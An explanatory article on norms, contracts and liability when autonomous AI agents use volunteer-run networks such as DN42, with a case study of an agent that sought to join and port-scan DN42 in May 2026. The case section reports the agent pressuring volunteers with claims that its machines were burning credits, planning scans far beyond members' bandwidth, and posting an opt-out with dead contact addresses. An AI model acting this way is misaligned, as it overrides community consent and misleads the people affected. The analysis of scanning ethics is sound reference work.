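# Norms and liability when autonomous agents act on community-run internet infrastructure

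## What is community-run infrastructure, and who stands behind an agent that uses it?

Community-run infrastructure is a shared network or online service that volunteers maintain and govern by rules they set themselves. Usually anyone who follows the rules may join. In 2026 the newcomers began to include AI agents. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, and it chooses and carries out steps towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. Agents applied for network addresses, announced scans, opened accounts and argued with maintainers, the volunteers with authority to admit, refuse, change or remove things in a project. When an agent breaks a local rule, the volunteers have to work out who is responsible for it, and sometimes no one they can reach is.

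The term covers quite different projects:

- DN42 is a hobby network that imitates the internet's backbone, so that people can practise running a piece of it. DN42 counts more than 1,500 member networks and has no central authority.
- A neighbourhood wireless network, such as guifi.net, grows as members put their own routers and antennas on their roofs, as CORDIS's *Building a taxonomy of alternative networks* describes.
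- A wiki, such as Wikipedia, is a website whose readers write and correct the pages.
- A free-software project, such as the operating system Debian, publishes programs that anyone may use, copy and change.
- A volunteer relay or time service lends out machines: Tor's relays pass on encrypted traffic for people who want privacy, and the servers of the NTP Pool tell other computers the time.

Unlike a commercial network, a community network is open to everyone, its members contribute the equipment and usually continue to own it, and it needs only minimal governance to coordinate addresses and routes (Saldana, Arcia-Moret and colleagues, *Alternative Network Deployments*, 2016). Because members usually own the equipment, a scan of the network reaches machines that belong to hundreds of people, and the maintainer who lets a newcomer in cannot consent on behalf of all of them.

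### Some networking terms

A network registry records who holds which addresses and network numbers. Regional bodies keep these records for the public internet, and the RIPE NCC covers Europe and the Middle East. It collects information about the holders, much as a bank checks its customers, and the police may need that information to find out who is responsible for a network. This description comes from Anghel's *Driving the ASN Truck Without a Licence*, a 2024 opinion piece whose criticism of hobby networks angered many readers.

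DN42 keeps its own registry as a shared folder of text files with a full history of changes. A newcomer writes a few files (a contact entry, a block of addresses, a network number) and submits them as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer must accept before it takes effect.

An autonomous system is a network run by a single administration, which decides how the network's traffic reaches other networks. An autonomous system number, or AS number, identifies it. BNIX's *What is an ASN?* explains that any network needs one to exchange traffic directly with others. The number contains no information about its holder. Anghel points out that a router cannot distinguish a hobbyist's number from a telephone company's, so anyone who wants to know who is behind a network depends on the registry entry being true.

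A routing session is a standing connection between the routers of two networks, over which each uses the Border Gateway Protocol to announce the addresses it can reach. DN42's members run their sessions through tunnels, which are virtual links across the ordinary internet. Both ends have to configure the session, so a newcomer stays cut off if nobody will connect with them, regardless of what the registry contains.

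A port scan looks for the services that a machine offers. A machine has 65,535 numbered entry points, called ports, for each of the two main transport protocols. A scanner sends probes to many of them and records the replies. The result is a list of ports that are open, closed or behind a firewall, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Network Service Scanning*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques. The port number only hints at the service behind it, and finding the exact software and version takes a further exchange with the service. A researcher counting web servers and an intruder looking for a weak one may send identical probes, which the receiving machine has no way to tell apart.

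### What an agent consists of

Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, counted a system as an agent only if it could work with minimal oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside itself and cope with vague instructions. A script that scans the same addresses every night would not qualify, because its author fixed every step in advance.

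*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of the laboratory agents that the researchers set up and then tried to break. Each agent had a language model, either Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5. Open-source software called OpenClaw connected the model to memory, tools, a schedule and messaging services. Each agent ran on a rented virtual machine and had credentials, including a Discord account and in many cases an email account. The agent's instructions were a set of text files that OpenClaw fed to the model at every turn. By default, OpenClaw also prompted the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, so an agent could act while nobody was at a keyboard.

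The agents could rewrite their own instruction files, so the file found after an incident may not be the one a person wrote. People still started most of what these agents did, and the agents tended to ask for directions even when told to work alone. But the scheduling was faulty during the experiment, so this is weak evidence about how much supervision later agents get.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the goal, which a person sets, and the means, which the agent chooses. This distinction matters for blame because someone who asks for an index of a network has not necessarily asked for a port scan, and may not know that one is under way.

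### The parties to an incident

Five parties can be involved when an agent causes trouble. The literature has no agreed names for them, and "provider" is especially ambiguous because people also use it for hosting companies and internet service providers.

| Party | What it controls | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: the person or organisation that sets the agent running | The goal, credentials and limits | "User" in Reed and colleagues; "owner" in Shapira and colleagues; "deployer" in the EU's AI Act |
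| Developer: the company or project that built the model or the software around it | Training, built-in safeguards, default settings | "Provider" in the AI Act |
| Host: the cloud or hosting company on whose machines the agent runs | The machine and its connection | "Cloud provider" |
| Account holder: whoever opened an account that the agent uses | The login and the means of payment | "Customer" in most contracts |
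| Community: the volunteers and members on the receiving end | Admission and removal | "Recipient" in Reed and colleagues |

One person or company may have several of these roles. A hobbyist who pays for a server and starts an agent on it is both operator and account holder. A company that sells an agent and runs it on its own machines is both developer and host.

The account holder needs a separate line because it can be someone who never dealt with the agent, such as an employer, a friend who lent a key, or the victim of a theft. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) of DigitalOcean, a large hosting company, makes customers responsible for breaches by anyone who uses their account, with or without permission. That settles who is responsible as between the customer and DigitalOcean, but it does not make the customer the agent's operator. A community that traces an agent to a named account may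 still have the wrong person.

Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. Developers know the weaknesses of their models but not what people will use them for, as Reed and colleagues observe, while users know the purpose but may not know the weaknesses. The community usually knows less than either, because it sees only an account name, a source address and whatever the agent writes. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and only seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them. These figures come from documentation at the end of 2025, not from tests of how the products behave. They also leave out the agents that hobbyists assemble from parts, which may well be more likely to visit a hobby network.

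### Courtesy, contract and law

The rules that apply to an agent's conduct come from three places, and each has its own means of enforcement.

Courtesy is what members of a community expect of one another. DN42's *Policies* says the network has no technical means of enforcing rules specific to port scans, and instead gives two "rules of politeness": announcing the scan on the mailing list beforehand, and offering an opt-out for owners who don't want their machine or network scanned. Peers enforce these rules by complaining, blocking traffic or closing their routing sessions with the offender. Other communities have written down their expectations much more fully, as in Wikipedia's approval process for bots, but the sanction is still exclusion from the project.

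A contract binds those who agreed to it. The most relevant one here is often between the host and the account holder. The community is not a party to that contract. It can complain to the host, but the host decides whether to act.

The law applies regardless of any agreement. Computer misuse laws punish certain uses of a computer without authorisation, which means permission, though its exact meaning depends on the law. Separately, civil liability allows a person who has suffered a loss to claim compensation from whoever is legally responsible for it.

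In an invented case, Iris, a student and a member of DN42, rents a server from the German company Hetzner and tells an agent to list every website on the network. The agent starts probing every address that night. Nobody has announced the scan on the mailing list, and there is no way to opt out.

Iris has broken DN42's courtesy rules through an agent whose method she did not choose. She has probably also broken her contract, since Hetzner's *Cloud and vServer Service Agreement* prohibits "the scanning of foreign networks or foreign IP addresses". If the agent had run on a router in her flat, under an internet contract that did not mention scanning, she might have broken only DN42's rules. If she had announced the scan a week ahead and honoured every opt-out, she would have followed DN42's two rules, but Hetzner's ban would still have applied. Hetzner might never notice the scan, because the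 probes would travel inside a tunnel.

It is harder to say whether Iris has also broken the law. Nmap's *Legal Issues*, part of the manual for a widely used scanner, states that a ban in a provider's terms "does not make port scanning illegal". American courts have given little guidance. The course notes on H2O, a library of free legal casebooks, mention only one decision directly about port scanning, from a federal court in Georgia in 2000. SANS Internet Storm Center's *A Bunch Of Bull in a China Shop* warns against reading much into it, since the case was civil and the ruling depended on what counted as damage. Logging in to a router that still has its factory password would be a much more serious matter for the agent under computer misuse law, and a polite announcement beforehand would not excuse it.

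### Why volunteers are exposed

Much of this equipment is small. According to DN42's *Getting Started*, any Linux machine that runs around the clock can serve as a member's router, and so can a suitable home router. A typical newcomer receives 32 IPv4 addresses. Probing every port on all of them over one protocol takes about 2.1 million probes. At the minimum size of 40 bytes each, the probes total about 84 megabytes, enough to fill a one-megabit-per-second line for eleven minutes. Most scans try far fewer ports, and the load would barely affect a fast connection. But DN42 members generally carry traffic for their neighbours too, so probes addressed to another network can cross a volunteer's home line. DN42 suggests that people with slow connections avoid carrying other networks' traffic.

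DN42 can run out of addresses. Its main IPv4 range holds 262,144, enough for at most 8,192 blocks of the typical size. A new member can have no more than 64 addresses at first. DN42 tells maintainers to challenge every request for more than the usual allocation, reasoning that allocating generously now would lead to much stricter limits later.

Those challenges take up unpaid time. Software checks each change to the registry, and then a maintainer reviews it by hand, typically in a once-a-day session, according to a 2024 copy of DN42's instructions. An agent can draft an application in minutes and answer every objection immediately, at little cost to its operator, but the maintainer has no more time than before. There is little documentation of how much work this has added. In May 2026, when an agent asked to join DN42 and index it, one member was already asking about a "recent surge of llm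 registrations", according to *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, but the member meant several applications, not hundreds.

The projects also take newcomers largely on trust. A person who registers with DN42 may give a nickname and leave out contact details, and the guide only asks people not to supply false ones. DN42 has a good reason to be lenient, because its registry is public and nobody can fully erase an entry from it. However, this also allows an operator to send in an agent and remain unknown.

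Finally, there may be nobody to bring a claim. DN42 has no central authority, and in many legal systems an informal group cannot easily sue in its own name. Each member would have to sue over their own loss, which might be an evening's work and a little electricity. Some of the participants DN42 lists are registered associations or limited companies, which could sue over damage to their own machines but not on behalf of the network. Wikipedia is in a better position because the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs its servers, is a legal entity and has lawyers.

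## What happened when an agent tried to join and scan DN42?

On 9 May 2026 an AI agent asked to join DN42 so that it could index the network. It filed an application, published a plan for very large scans and argued with members. On 10 May, someone who said they were its operator asked the volunteers for donations towards a cloud bill of $6,531.30. The agent never connected to DN42, and no scan took place.

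The main account is *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, which DN42 participant Lan Tian published on a personal blog on 13 May.

### The request and the refusal

The agent, using an account named JertLinc3522, opened an issue, a public request on the site where DN42 keeps its registry. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" whose user wanted it to register, get fully connected and "create an index of the network". It then asked an administrator to write the registry entries, because its system instructions prevented it from writing code in git repositories, the kind of shared folder that holds the registry. The agent also had a deadline, because its key to its user's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud hosting business, would expire the following week.

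The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and closed the issue. The agent answered that it could not write code in repositories "without explicit user permission", a looser rule than it had first given. Someone told it to ask its operator. It did, and the operator agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that retells the case.

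Members were discussing the request in DN42's chat channel before nine that morning, Pacific time, and the word "index" worried them. One member, Aerath, thought public data on DN42's networks and routes would be enough unless the agent was after individual machines. Another, burble, doubted that the routing records were available outside DN42. A third, gtsiam, suspected a scan of the whole network for machines to break into. Lan Tian also took the goal to mean port scanning. Port scanning alone was no reason to refuse, since scans are fairly common in DN42 and many members do not object to them if the scanner follows the two rules of politeness and keeps to a reasonable rate.

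### The plan for hourly scans

The agent filed its pull request later the same day. It proposed to scan all ports every hour, using five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines. Each has a network capacity of 22.5 gigabits per second, so together they could send 112.5 gigabits per second. The proposal gave the total as 100.

Many DN42 members run their part of the network on small rented servers with connections of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second. Together, the five machines had 112.5 to 1,125 times the capacity of one such connection.

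The agent argued that so much capacity would keep its data gathering "unobtrusive" because each scan would finish quickly. This would make some sense if the receiving end could keep up, but even a small part of each hourly burst would fill a 100-megabit connection, and both the probes and the owner's ordinary traffic would get lost.

The capacity was also poorly matched to the job. Probing every port on the 262,144 addresses of DN42's main IPv4 range takes about 17 billion probes over one protocol. At the minimum probe size, that is 687 gigabytes, which the five machines could in principle have sent in 49 seconds. Spreading the scan evenly over an hour would take only about 1.5 gigabits per second, but even that is too much for a newcomer who reaches the network through one member's 1-gigabit connection.

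No amount of capacity would have been enough for the agent's proposed scan of IPv6, the newer and far larger address system. The agent proposed to cover the whole private range from which DN42's members take their IPv6 addresses. That range has 2^120 addresses (about 10^36), or 72 quadrillion standard subnets of 2^64 addresses each. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*, burble estimated that sending one probe to each address in a single subnet would take on the order of a thousand years at 100 gigabits per second. The estimate holds up, since a connection of that speed can send about 260 million of the smallest probes per second and would need some 2,200 years to cover a subnet.

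### Arguing with the maintainers

Members raised these objections on the pull request. The agent changed some parts of its plan and defended others. It also reminded the maintainers several times that its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". This pressured the volunteers to approve the application quickly, although none of them had asked for the machines and the agent could have switched them off.

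Members then asked for a way to opt out. The agent put up an opt-out website, but the contact addresses on it did not exist, so an owner who wrote to one could not have known whether the scanner would skip their network.

The agent also started a sub-agent, a second agent to work on a task for it. The sub-agent joined the chat channel and classified the participants by how they behaved. A website then listed each person's "DN42 Network Color and Happiness Level", categories unrelated to running a network. By then, members were deliberately misleading the agent and giving it pointless work, so some of its stranger output may have been a response to their jokes.

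### The shutdown and the bill

After about 24 hours the operator stopped the agent because, according to a message on the pull request, "the cost too high and much charges on card". The operator still wanted the maintainers to accept the application, and promised to start a smaller agent with a restricted AWS key and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second. Scanning at that rate would have been enough to fill a slower member's entire connection. The operator seems to have seen the problem mainly as one of cost.

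The operator had put some limits on the agent. If the agent's messages were accurate, it needed permission to write to repositories, and its AWS key was due to expire within days. But neither limit restricted what it could spend in the meantime, and the operator had set no billing alarm or spending cap. An alarm might not have helped much. Practitioners cited in Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* say cloud billing runs roughly a day behind an agent's spending, so an operator relying on the bill might not have noticed a problem until nearly a day later.

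On 10 May someone claiming to be the same user emailed DN42's mailing list from a Proton Mail address. The sender said the AWS bill was $6,531.30 and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused. One of them, moohric, replied that DN42 was "a community of volunteers running a hobbyist network" and not a foundation with millions to spare. The user dropped the request and left the chat room.

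The operator also claimed that a refund was due because the agent, not a human, had made the mistake. It is hard to see who could have owed one. DN42 had received no money, AWS had supplied machines ordered with a valid key, and the model's developer was a separate party. *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* (2026), an analysis of this case and two others, rejects the operator's argument because a person had chosen to give an unsupervised agent a key with a high spending limit.

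AWS later cut the bill by 71 per cent, to $1,894, according to the operator. That is still a painful sum for a hobbyist, but Lan Tian conceded on 12 June that the word "bankrupted" in the title was an exaggeration.

### What the agent did, planned and said

Retellings of the case tend to run together things that happened and things that the agent only announced.

| | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
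| Did | Opened an issue, filed a pull request, answered objections, put up an opt-out site, sent a sub-agent into the chat | DN42 members saw it happen |
| Planned | To join the network and scan every port each hour | The text of the pull request |
| Only said | That its instructions barred it from writing code, that its key would soon expire, that five machines were running | The agent's own messages |

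The maintainers had not accepted the pull request when the operator stopped the agent. The agent therefore had no addresses or network number in DN42, and no routing session through which its probes could have reached anyone. The harm to the community was the time volunteers spent on it, though some of them clearly enjoyed themselves.

The type and number of the five machines are uncertain because they come from the agent's statements in the pull request, as *Three agent mishaps, one root cause* acknowledges. The bill also seems too high for five machines. If they ran for 24 hours and nothing else was on the bill, $6,531.30 is about $54 per machine per hour, while a machine of this size normally rents for a few dollars an hour. Outgoing traffic or other services could explain the difference. There may also have been more machines (moohric mentioned 30 servers when refusing the request), or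 the $6,531.30 figure may be wrong.

### The agent that had applied correctly

About two months earlier, another agent had asked to join DN42 on its operator's instructions. Lan Tian recalls that it submitted a correct pull request to register its network. The network never appeared in DN42's global routing table, which means it never connected to other participants.

So an agent could already follow the registration guide in the spring of 2026, despite the May agent's clumsy start. The May agent was the first to open an issue instead of following the guide, which made it conspicuous, and its stated purpose drew attention before it had applied for anything. Maintainers can learn much less from a correct application. If the May agent had filed one at the outset and not mentioned the index, the volunteers might have learned of its plan only when the probes arrived.

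### How far to trust the account

Lan Tian took part in the chat that the post describes, edited the logs to remove unrelated discussion and group related messages, and published the post in the blog's "Fun" category. Later retellings add little independent confirmation. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* was drafted with AI assistance from Lan Tian's post and a Hacker News discussion, and does not verify the bill. The evidence for the issue and the pull request is stronger because both appeared on DN42's own site, where other members read and answered them.

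Some people doubted from the start that an agent was behind the messages. On the first morning, Aerath said that the issue did not seem "very agentic" and that the talk of deadlines and AWS suggested a scam, but could not see what anyone would gain from it. The request for cryptocurrency the next day offered a possible motive, but an operator who really had run up such a bill might have sent the same email. Readers on Hacker News later suspected that somebody else had taken over the username for the last part of the exchange, and one reader could not tell whether the whole affair was real or performance art.

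*Three agent mishaps, one root cause* treats these doubts as a side issue because, whether the operator was sincere or trolling, a key with a high limit and no spending cap led to a four-figure bill. But that assumes the bill was real, and the evidence for it comes from the people whose sincerity is in doubt. The doubts also affect who was to blame. If a person typed the agent's messages, that person chose the scanning method as well as the goal. If an impostor wrote the later messages, the claim that the mistake was the agent's is not evidence of the real operator's attitude.

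It is equally unclear how much of the plan came from the operator. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*, the agent did exactly what its system prompt asked for. The only evidence of what the operator asked for is the agent's summary, which mentions an index but not a scan, machines or a schedule.

### The questions the case leaves

The agent published its plan before sending any probes, and it offered an opt-out of sorts. Did proposing the scan break DN42's norms, or would only starting it have done so? How much notice, and what kind of opt-out, would have made an hourly scan acceptable?

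The operator may never have read DN42's rules. It is unclear whether an agent that reads or ignores a community's rules can commit its operator to anything. The AWS contract raises a similar problem, since the agent ordered machines that the operator may not have known about.

No machine in DN42 received a probe, so there was probably nothing to prosecute. If the scan had gone ahead, a court might have had to decide whether probing open ports without the owners' permission is an offence, whether flooding their connections is an offence, and what the operator needed to know or intend.

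The operator is the only person known to have claimed compensation. The volunteers lost hours of their time, but some of them also set out to increase the operator's costs. It is unclear whether either side could recover anything from the other or from the model's developer, or how the volunteers would have begun a claim with only a username and an email address that may have belonged to someone else.

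## What do internet measurement norms require before a scan?

Proposing a scan in public is consistent with measurement norms. Since 1991, researchers have asked one another to publish their plans, and DN42's first rule is to announce a scan on the mailing list. The problems with the May 2026 agent's plan were the capacity it meant to use and an opt-out whose contact addresses did not exist.

Most of the norms come from researchers who scanned other people's machines and then had to answer the complaints. The norms are voluntary. Universities and conference reviewers put some pressure on academics to follow them, but not on hobbyists who run agents.

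### Notice, permission and consent

*Guidelines for Internet Measurement Activities* (Cerf, 1991) sets conditions for measuring the internet. Cerf wrote it for the Internet Activities Board, which guided the network's technical development. The data must not violate privacy, security or acceptable use rules, and published statistics should not identify individual users or institutions. Researchers should make their goals, methods and plans easy to find. They should warn the Computer Emergency Response Team, which handled security incidents, if their probes could look like a break-in, and they must contact the service providers if their work affects operations. The measurement must not unduly load networks or machines, and passively watching traffic should be the first choice where feasible. A measurement that would unduly burden a remote machine or network needs explicit permission beforehand.

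These conditions require notice before a light scan and consent before a heavy one. Cerf did not say how much load is undue, so the person planning the scan has to judge that first, and the people receiving it may disagree.

Asking permission became harder as scanners got faster. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a program that could probe one port on every public IPv4 address in under 45 minutes over a gigabit connection. Some earlier surveys had taken three months. The researchers argued that nobody could ask the owners of all those machines in advance. The internet also had no general equivalent of robots.txt, the file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Researchers could only keep the harm small and let people opt out afterwards.

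They recommended seven practices:

- Coordinate with the administrators of the network that the scan starts from.
- Check that the scan will not overwhelm that network or its provider.
- Use web pages and address names on the scanning machines to show that the scan is benign.
- Explain its purpose and scope in every communication.
- Offer a simple opt-out and honour requests promptly.
- Scan no more widely or often than the research needs.
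- Spread the probes over time or over several source addresses where feasible.

Durumeric and colleagues ran about 200 internet-wide scans in a year under these rules, and 145 recipients wrote to them, about a quarter of them home users. Most were civil and either warned that a machine might be infected or asked to be excluded. Fifteen threatened legal action or a retaliatory attack, and the researchers received attack traffic in two cases. They excluded 91 organisations and individuals, who held 0.11 per cent of public IPv4 addresses. These numbers are small for so much scanning, but they include only people who noticed the probes, traced them and wrote to the researchers.

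*The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012) adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (weighing probable harms against benefits), justice in who bears the burden, and respect for law and the public interest. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. An ethics board may waive consent if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, the research could not practicably be done without it, and the researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate.

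Under internet measurement norms, consent to one use does not cover another, and one member's consent does not bind the rest of a group. A DN42 member who agrees to a routing session with a newcomer has therefore not agreed to a scan. A company that runs a network can sometimes consent for its customers, but no company runs DN42.

The argument for scanning without consent depends largely on the size of the internet. Amin, Athar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement*, interviewed a researcher who would have had to contact some 60,000 network administrators before one scan and expected the replies to take years. DN42 has only about 1,500 networks, and it has a mailing list. Getting permission from every member would still be slow, but asking on the list takes one message, so someone scanning DN42 has a much weaker excuse for not asking at all.

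In *Addressing Ethical Considerations in Network Measurement Papers* (2016), Partridge and Allman thought their field had no shared norms to write down yet. They proposed that every measurement paper include an ethics section discussing whether collecting the data could reasonably be expected to harm anyone and, if so, what the researchers did about it. They expected these sections to gradually produce norms and to give reviewers stated reasoning to criticise.

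By then the scan is over, though, and a hobbyist's agent submits no paper. The agent could still answer Partridge and Allman's question before it starts scanning. The community's mailing list would be a good place to post the answer, since its readers include the people who would bear any harm.

### How pace changes the effect of a scan

An agent that joins a community network of 1,000 machines and probes all 65,535 ports on each of them once an hour, over one protocol, sends 65.5 million probes an hour, or about 18,200 a second. The smallest probe is a 40-byte packet that takes up 84 bytes on an Ethernet link, including padding and the compulsory gap between transmissions. At that size, the scan uses about 12 megabits per second, and each machine receives about 18 probes a second, or 12 kilobits per second.

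For most machines that is negligible. But the agent could send the same probes in a different order or at a different speed:

| How the agent sends the probes | Total rate | What each machine receives |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour, spread evenly over all machines | 12 Mbit/s, constantly | 12 kbit/s, constantly |
| Every hour, one machine after another | 12 Mbit/s, constantly | 12 Mbit/s for 3.6 seconds an hour |
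| Every hour, in random order at 1 gigabit per second | 1 Gbit/s for 44 seconds an hour | 1 Mbit/s for 44 seconds an hour |
| Once a week, spread evenly over all machines | 73 kbit/s, constantly | 73 bit/s, constantly |

The third row shows the approach that the May agent defended as unobtrusive, but at a far lower speed than the agent proposed. Each machine could handle its share of the probes, but if one member's 100-megabit line carried all of them, the traffic would be ten times more than the line could take. The same scan would use an eighth of that line if it were spread over the hour, and would be hard to notice if it were spread over a week.

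A closed port normally answers each probe with a refusal, so a scan also produces a similar amount of traffic in the other direction, often over a slower upload connection. Scans also take up memory on some routers, which keep a record of every connection they forward. If 32 of the machines sit behind one such router, it has to create about 580 records a second. If it keeps each record for two minutes, it needs room for about 70,000, which may be too many for a cheap home device.

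The same scan rate puts more load on a small network than on the whole internet because the probes go to fewer addresses. At full speed, ZMap sent 1.37 million probes a second, 75 times as many as the agent in this example. But it tried one port per address and took the addresses in random order, so a block of 256 addresses received about one probe every ten seconds. In the example, 256 machines would receive about 4,700 probes a second. ZMap's current documentation tells users to scan at the slowest speed necessary, and to go slower still when the target space is smaller. An agent that copied a rate from a paper on internet-wide scanning could do serious damage on DN42.

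No rate is safe for all equipment. Amin and colleagues invited all 26 members of one European measurement group and interviewed the 16 who agreed. Almost all those who sent probes limited their rate, but problems still occurred. One scan of a million addresses overwhelmed a router that had been misconfigured to answer for a vast range, and nobody could connect through it. A doctoral student's first measurement cut off the student's own institute. Another researcher sent about one routing announcement a second and still got requests to slow down. The interviews cover a single group and rely on self-reports, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

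Consent can also reduce the harm a scan does, because the owner can choose a quiet hour, exclude an old router that might crash and ignore the resulting alarms. Without consent, the owner may spend an evening investigating what looks like an attack, even if the scan uses hardly any bandwidth. Partridge and Allman thought that a single probe does slight harm at most, and that a persistent, fast series of probes could reasonably look like an attack. They disagreed about where between the two an experiment becomes seriously harmful.

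The results of a slow scan can still do harm. One researcher in the European group pointed out that scan data could make an excellent target list for criminals. An index of DN42 would record which members run outdated software, and anyone who obtained it could use it long after the scan ended.

### Saying who is scanning

An owner who sees unexpected probes needs to know whom to ask about them. In 2023 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued *Attribution of Internet Probes* (Vyncke, Donnet and Iurman), which recommends two ways for a scanner to identify its probes.

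People running a scan can identify themselves to recipients in two ways. The first is to run a web server on the scanning machine with a text file called probing.txt at a fixed path. The recipient looks up the hostname for the probe's source address and opens the file there, which lists a contact, an expiry date, the languages the scanning team can read and a one-line description of the measurement. The second is to put a web address, email address or phone number inside the probe itself.

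The contact file does not affect the measurement, but it does not work if the scanner's address is shared with other machines or keeps changing. Contact details inside the probe work in those cases, but some networks discard probes with unusual contents, which can distort the results. A scanner can use both, so the recipient can check one against the other.

Vyncke and colleagues warn that a probe's label does not prove who sent it. A malicious scanner could give somebody else's email address, and that person would receive the complaints. Anyone who receives a probe and cannot confirm the details in its label should treat it as unlabeled.

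An agent could write such a file in seconds. The method would suit DN42, which has its own name service and directory of network holders. But the file's usefulness depends on the contact it lists. Vyncke and colleagues recommend a group address over a personal one for privacy reasons, so a file that follows their advice may list a mailbox that only the agent reads, or that nobody reads.

### Why opt-outs often fail

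Scanners that identify themselves often accept opt-out requests by email. On its *Opt-Out Page*, Georgia Tech lists the address ranges its scans come from, asks network owners to send the ranges they want excluded, and promises an immediate response. Microsoft also gives an email address for exclusion requests.

Many other scanners offer no working opt-out. In *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*, Kasama, Endo and colleagues (2025) studied traffic to a darknet, which here means a range of unused addresses that receive only unsolicited traffic. They identified 46 organisations that scan the internet. Nearly 70 per cent of the scanners that seemed to be conducting surveys did not reveal their identity. Of the scanners that could be identified, about half had no effective opt-out. If both percentages apply to the same population, only about one survey scanner in seven identified itself and had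 a working opt-out.

Kasama and colleagues also found that only seven scanners checked whether an opt-out request came from the legitimate administrator. Without a check, anyone can remove someone else's network from a survey. This is a nuisance for a security researcher but hardly matters for an index of a hobby network, because losing some data is less serious than probing a network after its owner has said no. An agent building such an index should probably accept every request, even though false ones might remove much of DN42 from it.

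Opting out also depends on the owner noticing the scan, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that a scan did no harm. A researcher in the European study described administrators whose mail servers crashed under measurement traffic. The administrators restarted the servers, which crashed again, and never complained because they never learned the cause.

A standard signal would save owners from writing to every scanner separately. A 2022 proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force for such a signal did not convince experienced members of its mailing list. One of them, John Levine, wrote that malicious scanners would scan anyway, and saw little use for a standard except where the scanner and the owner already know each other. westhawk (2022), in *Proposal for scantxt; scanning opt-in/out, identification, verification, notification, and reporting*, replied to Levine that declaring a system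 off limits would attract hackers.

These objections are weaker inside DN42, because its members have registered and a signal there would be meant for newcomers who want to behave well.

### The rules on DN42 and Tor

dn42 bases its two rules of politeness on the point that a scan "can be perceived as very intrusive", depending on how someone carries it out. It admits that it has no standard way to signal that a network does not want scans. Members have discussed using routing announcements, the registry or the mailing list, and the page suggests a table on the wiki, whose only row is a made-up example. The rules were not a response to the May agent. An earlier copy of the page, dn42's *Network / Port scans*, already had them before the agent arrived.

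The registry looks like the best of these options. Scanners already have to consult it to find which addresses are in use, and because maintainers check changes to it, a prankster would have trouble opting out somebody else's network. Currently, each scanner has to invent its own opt-out, and owners have to find it in time.

The two rules set no notice period or maximum speed, and they do not require the scanner to wait for an answer. A scanner could announce a scan at noon, start at one and claim to have complied. Under Cerf's conditions, a scan that would unduly burden members' connections also needs their explicit permission, however early it is announced. For a lighter scan, reasonable notice gives a volunteer with a job time to read the message and reply, which suggests days rather than hours. Durumeric and colleagues limit scan frequency to what the purpose requires, so an hourly scan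 needs a reason to run that often. The list of websites on a hobby network probably changes little from one hour to the next.

A scan can do more harm to Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays. Some of its entry points, called bridges, are kept off the public list so that censors cannot easily block them, and a broad enough scan can find them. Limiting the scan's speed would not prevent that harm. The Tor Project asks researchers to experiment on their own traffic or on a private test network where they can, and to collect no more data than they need. Its Research Safety Board also comments on research plans that people submit. DN42 has no such board, so its mailing list is the only place where anyone is likely to review a plan.

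### Which duties can an agent meet alone?

An agent can do most of the technical work, often more patiently than a person would, but duties that involve a promise or a dispute are harder for it.

| Duty | What an agent can do alone | Where it needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing data first | Search the registry and routing records | Not needed |
| Test before scanning | Run the scanner on its own machines | Someone willing to be the first outside target |
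| Limit the load | Calculate and set a rate | Owners who know which equipment is fragile |
| Announce the plan | Write and post it | An operator who has read it and stands by it |
| Identify the probes | Publish probing.txt and name its machines | A contact who will still be there next month |
| Honour opt-outs | Exclude addresses at once | Someone to settle disputes over ownership |
| Get permission for a heavy scan | Ask | Owners to agree, and an operator to guarantee the conditions |
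| Stop when something breaks | Halt the scan, if the agent is still working | Someone who can switch off the machine |
| Put harm right | Apologise and explain | Someone with money, time or authority |

Following the first duty would have removed much of the need for the May scan. In a note on research scanners, SANS Internet Storm Center urges people to consider existing scan data before starting their own scans. One DN42 member remarked at the time that public data might have been enough for the index. An index built from that data would not list every website, but the operator might have been satisfied with it.

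Complaints are where an agent seems to have the greatest advantage. The researchers whom Amin and colleagues interviewed described answering within 24 hours and watching the complaints mailbox over weekends and Christmas. One had learned not to start a scan at a weekend, when nobody might be around to answer if it broke something. An agent can reply at any hour. (The weekend advice may not suit a hobby network anyway, since its members may have more time on a Saturday, the day the May agent filed its plan.)

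But a quick reply is of little use if the agent itself is the problem. An agent that has misread an address range may repeat the mistake when it answers the complaint, and wrongly assure the owner that the probes have stopped. The scan can also outlast the agent, because the agent typically starts a separate scanning program that may keep running after the agent's credit runs out or its session ends. Nobody then reads the mailbox, and the owner's only option may be to block the traffic. An agent could reduce this risk by setting the scanner to stop unless a person confirms every day that it should continue.

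The texts place responsibility on whoever starts the measurement. Cerf addresses "any individual initiating a network measurement activity", and ZMap's documentation makes users responsible for being good internet citizens. When an agent starts a scan, this suggests that its operator is responsible. But an operator who doesn't know a scan is about to start cannot announce it or answer for its speed. The operator could prevent this with a standing instruction not to probe other people's machines until the operator has approved the targets, rate and announcement.

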